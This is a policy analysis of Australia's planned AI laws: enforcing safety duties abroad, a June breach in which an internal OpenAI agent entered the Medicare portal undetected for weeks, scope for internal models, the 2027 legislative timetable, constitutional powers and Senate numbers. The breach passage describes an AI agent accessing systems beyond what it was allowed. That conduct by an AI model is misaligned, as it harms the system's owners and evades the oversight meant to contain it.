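The safety duties would be easiest to enforce against Anthropic because it has a data centre lease in Queensland. The government could attach the duties to approvals and contracts, which would give the regulator ample power because Anthropic would have property and a large investment at stake if it broke them.

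Most developers sell to Australians from abroad. If Charlton's estimate is right, Australians spend A$5–8 billion a year on AI, which is revenue worth protecting but a small part of the world market. The regulator could take a foreign developer to the Federal Court and collect a fine from its Australian subsidiary or from customers' payments. The social media company X fought a fine of A$610,500 from the eSafety Commissioner over its answers to questions about child abuse material, and lost in 2024 and again on appeal in 2025. Australian regulators can therefore win these cases, but this one took almost two years and the fine was very small for a company of X's size.

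The last resort would be to stop a company from operating in Australia, but that would hurt its Australian customers more than the company. A threat to cut off the best models over a late report would not be very believable. The threat of a large fine would be believable, which is another reason to tie the maximum fine to revenue.

The duties would be hard to enforce against a company with no Australian business. In 2021 the privacy regulator ordered Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to stop collecting Australians' images and to destroy those it had. In 2024 the regulator stopped pursuing the company without confirming that it had complied. Enforcement could fail in the same way if such a company published its model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, for anyone to download. Australians could run the model on their own computers, and the regulator would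 have no sales to block and perhaps nobody to fine.

Getting information from abroad is a separate problem. The AI Safety Institute can test a public model from Canberra, but it can't inspect an internal model in San Francisco unless the company lets it. The regulator also can't know about an incident that the company doesn't disclose. Cooperation with foreign governments would help with both. The bill could let the institute accept evaluations by its British or American counterparts, and could require companies to send Australia a copy of any incident report they give another government, if it concerns Australian systems.

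Politics may matter as much as law. American diplomats have already objected to parts of the online safety bill, and they might object more strongly if an Australian regulator wanted to inspect unreleased models from leading American AI companies. But OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting, so the strongest American objections would probably be to evaluations and fines.

### Would the duties have prevented the June breach?

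The reporting duty could not have prevented the breach, and would have brought the news forward by at most 29 days. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia 83 days after the breach, and its security team had recorded the incident by day 54. If the time limit had run from then, Australia would have known by 15 August under a 72-hour limit, or by 27 August under California's 15-day limit, still ten weeks after the breach.

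Most of the delay came from OpenAI not noticing, or at least not recording, what its agent had done, and a duty to report wouldn't fix that. It could reward companies that don't look for incidents, unless the time limit also runs from when a competent company should have found the incident. The security duty would help more if it required companies to monitor agents while they run. According to Xinhua, Kwon gave evidence that OpenAI has since added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model accesses the internet in a way it shouldn't. If the company had done this before June, someone might have stopped the agent within minutes. Of the six duties, strict security controls with a containment requirement would have had the best chance of preventing the breach.

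Independent evaluation might have helped, but only if the institute had tested the internal agent and not just the public version of ChatGPT. Requiring a published framework would not have made much difference, because OpenAI had already published one in 2023.

No duty on OpenAI would have fixed the website, and a criminal using a similar agent would not have emailed Services Australia afterwards. The parliamentary committee recognised this when it asked the government to immediately review how it protects its data. In October, the government had to take down and patch several websites after researchers overseas used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. Burke said Australia needed to use the technology to find vulnerabilities "before others do", which is close to what Angus Taylor had asked for in July. The government needs to both regulate AI companies and secure its own websites,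 but it can secure the websites without waiting for a bill.

The government could also fix its own part of the delay now by giving AI companies a contact who answers at any hour and is responsible for telling the Prime Minister's office the same day. This would have saved up to nine days in September at almost no cost.

### Models the public never uses

The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model. Australians could not buy it, and OpenAI did not train it under any Australian permit. Whether the six duties would apply to a future internal model depends on how the bill defines their scope.

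If the six duties cover only "frontier models made available in Australia", they would not apply to a company's unreleased models, and another breach like the one in June would fall outside them. If they cover every frontier model built or run by a company that does business in Australia, the regulator could demand containment and a prompt report. Albanese promised controls "across all stages of development and deployment", according to Xinhua's summary, which suggests the broader scope. But that scope would also make an Australian regulator responsible for research in California that may never affect Australia, and OpenAI would have a good case for narrowing it.

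A workable clause could require containment and incident reporting for any model that can reach the internet, because such a model can reach Australian systems from anywhere. It could require evaluations and published frameworks only for models that Australians can use. A company would have fewer duties for its internal research, but it would still have to keep its agents out of other people's computers and tell Australia quickly if one got in.

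## How the standards become law, and whether early 2027 is feasible

A rule for internal models, like almost every other part of the plan, needs an Act of Parliament. As of early December 2026 the government had published neither a bill nor an exposure draft. The main dates are:

- 15 July 2026: Albanese announces the standards and sets up the Office of AI.
- 26 August: He takes the plan to National Cabinet.
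- 18 September to 9 October: His department consults the public on large data centres and AI training.
- 10 November: He announces the six safety duties and a regulator to enforce them.
- 24 November: Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes its final report.
- Early 2027: The government's target for legislation.

The three-week consultation came before the safety announcement, so respondents could not comment on the six duties. PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* listed energy, water, location, infrastructure, skills and size thresholds as its topics.

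An AI bill separate from the standards is already before Parliament. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced it on 7 September. It would make federal agencies assess the risks of automated decisions and explain them to the people affected. Private members' bills rarely pass without the government's support.

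### What the state and territory leaders agreed

In July Albanese said he would ask the premiers and chief ministers to agree to his approach. Just before they met, Grattan predicted a fight with Queensland (*Albanese to seek state cooperation on data centres*, 2026).

The official statement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026), records that the leaders agreed that AI was a "generational opportunity" for Australia and that governments need to manage the effects of large data centres on energy, water and land. The rest of the AI section describes what the Commonwealth intends to do, including working with the states on consistent mandatory standards. The leaders signed an updated national agreement on guns that day, but they signed nothing on AI, and no state undertook to pass a law or change its planning rules.

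The statement went out under all nine leaders' names, so none of them objected strongly enough to keep the plan out of it. But Clayton Utz overstates the agreement when it calls the outcome a shared commitment by nine governments. Information Age reported that Queensland and the Northern Territory claimed victory, and the next day SBS News' *Australia wants more data centres* (2026) still described resistance to the proposed legislation.

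### Introduced or passed?

The government gave two versions of its timetable on the same day. In his speech, Albanese said he would aim "to bring the legislation to Parliament early next year", which means introducing a bill. In the media release, he and his colleagues expected the standards to be "legislated" by then, which normally means Parliament has passed the bill.

Commentators are divided in the same way. Information Age, Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) and Lander & Rogers' *Australian AI regulation* expected a bill to reach Parliament early in 2027, while the research centre ADM+S wrote that the standards would be legislated by then. According to the August statement, the Commonwealth intends "to legislate" in early 2027, and Neely was still giving that timetable on 25 November.

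The speech is the better guide, because a government decides when to introduce a bill but can't decide when the Senate will pass it.

The safety duties are less certain. On 10 November EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for introducing the safety legislation and would consult further before giving details. Ten days later, its *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) still described the regulator as planned. But Information Age reported that the duties would come under the forthcoming standards, which have a target date. These reports can all be true if the government keeps its early 2027 target for data centres and training, and adds the safety duties to the same bill only if they are ready.

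### One bill or several

The government hasn't said how many bills it plans. Albanese promised one framework, and in July Ayres spoke of "this legislation" as covering both large data centres and frontier training, but the August statement refers to "AI laws". That month, Baker McKenzie described the government as still consulting on whether creators needed further legislation and, if so, in what form.

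Several bills seem more likely than one. Parliament could put the data centre duties and training conditions in a new Act, but it would make any copyright changes by amending the Copyright Act, and would probably put a "failure to prevent" offence in the Criminal Code. A levy would need its own taxing bill.

Splitting the package would stop a fight over copyright from delaying rules on water. But the AI companies want copyright settled before they train models in Australia, so a bill limited to data centres would put off the part of the plan that the government hopes will earn the most.

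### How national rules could bind in the states

The government has not said which constitutional powers it would use in areas the states control, such as planning and water, but it has three main options.

The government could ask Parliament to pass a law that binds companies directly. The most useful power is the corporations power in section 51 of the Constitution, which covers foreign companies and Australian trading and financial companies. In 2006 the High Court ruled five to two that the Howard government could use this power to put most private employers under a national workplace law. Nearly all data centre operators and AI developers are companies, so Parliament could forbid them to run a large data centre that doesn't meet the standards, even if a state has approved the centre.

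Federal environment law already requires some projects to get national approval as well as state approval. It also lets the Commonwealth accredit a state's process, so that a developer goes through one assessment instead of two. Accreditation would suit the standards too, because the government has promised to complement state planning and not duplicate it.

The Commonwealth's powers over communications, taxation, copyright and trade could fill gaps.

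Clayton Utz's lawyers thought it unclear whether the Commonwealth could have overridden the states on energy, but the legal risk looks modest for privately owned data centres. In 1983 the High Court even upheld federal laws that stopped Tasmania's own electricity commission from building a dam. The Commonwealth has less power to direct state governments. It can't make laws that seriously impair a state's ability to govern, and it generally can't require state officials to administer a federal scheme without the state's consent. It could therefore stop a company from opening a data centre in a bad location, but it couldn't make Queensland zone land for a better site.

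The fuel concession to Queensland also raises a problem under section 99 of the Constitution, which bars the Commonwealth from preferring one state over another in laws on trade, commerce or revenue. An exemption for any state-owned generator would be safer than one that named Queensland.

The second route is for the states to pass matching laws. The national electricity law works this way. South Australia's Parliament enacts it, and the other states and territories on the main grid apply it as their own. A matching scheme avoids most constitutional arguments but needs every parliament to cooperate. King wants national rules to stop any one state from seizing the benefits of data centres, or avoiding the costs, at the country's expense. A state with that aim would have the most reason to stay out of a matching scheme.

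The third route is to change the electricity market rules, which the AEMC can do without a federal bill. This suits technical questions, such as who pays for a transmission upgrade, but the process is slow and the rules don't apply in Western Australia.

| Part of the plan | Route it seems to need | Who could hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for renewable power | Commonwealth law | The Senate |
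| Firm supply, emergency power cuts and grid costs | Electricity market rules, perhaps with changes to the law behind them | The AEMC, energy ministers and state parliaments |
| Water | Commonwealth law for minimum efficiency; state law for charges and supply | The Senate and the states |
| Siting | State planning law, perhaps with a national check | Each state |
| Community engagement and skills | Commonwealth law, with states applying it in their approvals | The Senate and the states |
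| Training conditions and safety duties | Commonwealth law | The Senate |
| Copyright | Commonwealth law | The Senate |

The certificates have a good precedent. Since 2001 a federal law has required electricity retailers and other large buyers of wholesale power to surrender renewable energy certificates or pay a charge. The Commonwealth therefore doesn't need Queensland's permission to create a similar duty for data centres, although the rest of the plan may depend on the state's cooperation.

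### The remaining steps

The dates below are illustrative. Parliament normally returns from its summer break in February, and the fast schedule assumes that the government has a bill ready by then and that the Senate cooperates. The ordinary schedule allows time for comments on a draft.

| Step | What happens | Fast | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Cabinet settles the policy and parliamentary drafters write the bill | By early February 2027 | By early February 2027 |
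| Exposure draft | The public comments on the text; the government can skip this | Skipped | February to March |
| Introduction | A minister presents the bill to the House of Representatives | February | Late March |
| Committee inquiry | Usually a Senate committee takes evidence and suggests changes | Two or three weeks | April and May |
| House | Members debate and vote | Early March | May |
| Senate | Senators pass, amend or reject the bill; the House must agree to any amendments | Late March | June |
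| Assent | The Governor-General signs the bill into law | April | July |
| Subordinate rules | Ministers or a regulator fill in the technical details | Late 2027 | First half of 2028 |
| Commencement | Companies have to comply with the main duties | Early 2028 | Second half of 2028 |

The Senate's procedures make the slower version more likely. When a minister introduces a bill and it reaches the Senate in the same block of sittings, the Senate normally puts off debate until the next block. A bill introduced in February would therefore wait until about May, after the autumn sittings had ended. Senators often vote to make an exception, but the government needs a majority for that too.

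Assent wouldn't settle every requirement either. An Act might require data centres to use water efficiently but leave the maximum number of litres to the rules. Either house of Parliament can normally disallow such rules if a member or senator gives notice within 15 sitting days after they are tabled. A company may have to wait until that period ends to know exactly what it must do.

### Who could supply a majority in the Senate

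Labor won 94 of the 150 seats in the House in 2025, so it can pass the bill there alone. In the 76-seat Senate it needs 39 votes. After the 2025 election, and Senator Dorinda Cox's move from the Greens to Labor that June, the numbers were:

| Group | Seats, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Labor | 29 |
| Coalition | 27 |
| Greens | 10 |
| One Nation | 4 |
| Other parties and independents | 6 |

On those numbers, Labor could pass a bill with either the Coalition or the Greens. With the Greens it would have exactly 39 votes, so a single absence or change of party could matter. Without either, Labor would need all ten other senators, and One Nation is unlikely to vote with the independent senator Lidia Thorpe on many bills.

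The two possible partners want opposite things on energy. The Greens want a moratorium on big data centres and object to gas, whereas the Coalition objects to the preference for renewables. The Coalition is the easier partner, particularly after the August concessions, because Andrew Bragg has said the opposition would not block power and water laws, although he said this before anyone had seen a bill.

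Safety may be easier to legislate, because Coalition members of the joint committee have already backed independent checks of AI companies. Copyright looks hardest, because Michaelia Cash has attacked the leaked schemes, and if the Coalition votes against them, Labor will need every Greens senator to accept a deal that many creators oppose. Labor may therefore need different majorities for safety and copyright, which is another reason to expect more than one bill.

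Dynamic Business reports that the committee's members spent months hearing from industry, unions and researchers. That work might shorten a later inquiry into the bill. But in October The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the committee's earlier letter of recommendations. Senators who share that concern will probably want to examine the bill themselves.

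### How long the social media ban took

Albanese cited the ban on social media accounts for under-16s as proof that Australia could regulate technology companies when others said it couldn't. The ban is also the best guide to how quickly his government can regulate.

The government announced on 10 September 2024 that it would legislate a minimum age for social media. A minister introduced the bill on 21 November, and Parliament passed it on 29 November, 80 days after the announcement. Platforms then had until 10 December 2025 to comply. The whole process took fifteen months, including just over twelve after Parliament had voted.

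The public consultation on the standards was still open on 3 October 2026, 80 days after their announcement, which is as long as the ban took. If Parliament passed the standards at the end of March 2027, they would have taken 259 days, more than three times as long.

Parliament could deal with the ban quickly because its central duty was simple: platforms had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The Coalition supported it, and the eSafety Commissioner already existed to enforce it. The Senate inquiry gave the public about a day to make submissions, received some 15,000 of them and reported within a week. That was much too little time to examine even a short bill, and the same process would be a poor model for a bill that affects electricity prices and copyright.

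The government used the following year to decide which services the ban covered, while the eSafety Commissioner explained what counted as reasonable steps. The standards will need similar work for power, water and AI training, and the government will probably have to set up a new regulator too. If that also took a year, a law passed in March 2027 would take effect around March 2028.

### The case that early 2027 is feasible

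The Office of AI has been working on the standards since July. It had the March expectations to start from, and by February it will have had nearly four months to study the submissions. Telecompaper reports that the joint committee supports national standards for data centres and conditions on companies that train advanced models. The ban was also not the only law Parliament passed quickly. It passed the digital duty of care in November (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation*), less than three months after the government announced its model.

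A short bill would help most in meeting the early 2027 date. It could set out the main duties, name a regulator and leave the numbers to subordinate rules, much as the social media law left the meaning of "reasonable steps" to later guidance. The government could introduce such a bill in February or March even if it had not settled its dispute with Queensland over gas. The electricity rules could change on a separate timetable.

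A short Act, however, would give investors little of the certainty Albanese promised them until the rules came out. Corrs Chambers Westgarth expects decisions made before the bill's introduction to shape companies' obligations and the wider market. If the government leaves those decisions to the rules, it will meet its deadline by leaving most of the uncertainty to be resolved later.

### The case that it is not

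The government has not published any draft legislation, and it still has to decide policy questions such as how much of its power a data centre must offset, what a company may do when a copyright owner doesn't reply, and how large the safety fines will be. EconoTimes noted in November that nobody had published an estimate of what the safety duties would cost companies. Officials can work around one gap like this when drafting a law, but working around all of them over a summer holiday is harder.

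The August statement also commits the Commonwealth to developing the standards with eight other governments, two of which had just won concessions by resisting. If the Commonwealth waits for all of them to agree, it will probably miss the early 2027 date. If it goes ahead without them, the states may be slow to add the national conditions to their own approvals, and developers would then face the extra layer of rules that the Commonwealth has promised to avoid.

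The government's record on AI is mixed too. It proposed the mandatory guardrails in September 2024 but never introduced a bill. Parliament passed a first round of privacy reforms in late 2024, but almost two years later the next round had reached only an exposure draft. The social media ban and the duty of care moved faster, but they dealt largely with harm to children online, where ministers had a popular cause and an existing regulator. Data centres have neither, although anger over NextDC's power lines suggests voters may come to care about them.

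These objections are stronger against passing the law early in 2027 than against introducing it. The government seems more likely than not to introduce a first bill on data centres and training by the end of March, because it can make the bill as short as it needs to. Parliament would pass it by then only if almost everything went right, including a Senate vote to skip the usual delay. The safety duties could easily come later, and if the government delays the whole package to include them, it will probably miss even the date for introduction.

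Few of the main duties are likely to bind anyone before 2028. That is later than the timeline Joe Rafalowicz of Greenpeace criticised in July, when he complained in Climate Control News' *2027 too little, too late* (2026) that the government had no plans to regulate data centres until at least 2027. The next ordinary federal election is due by May 2028, so a new government could change the law or its rules just as companies start to comply.

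The government could act sooner on the largest projects through foreign investment law, which already lets the Treasurer attach conditions to many purchases of Australian land and businesses by overseas companies. Power and water conditions on new foreign-owned data centres would cover only some of the market, and companies would complain about unequal treatment, but the Treasurer could impose them without waiting for the Senate.
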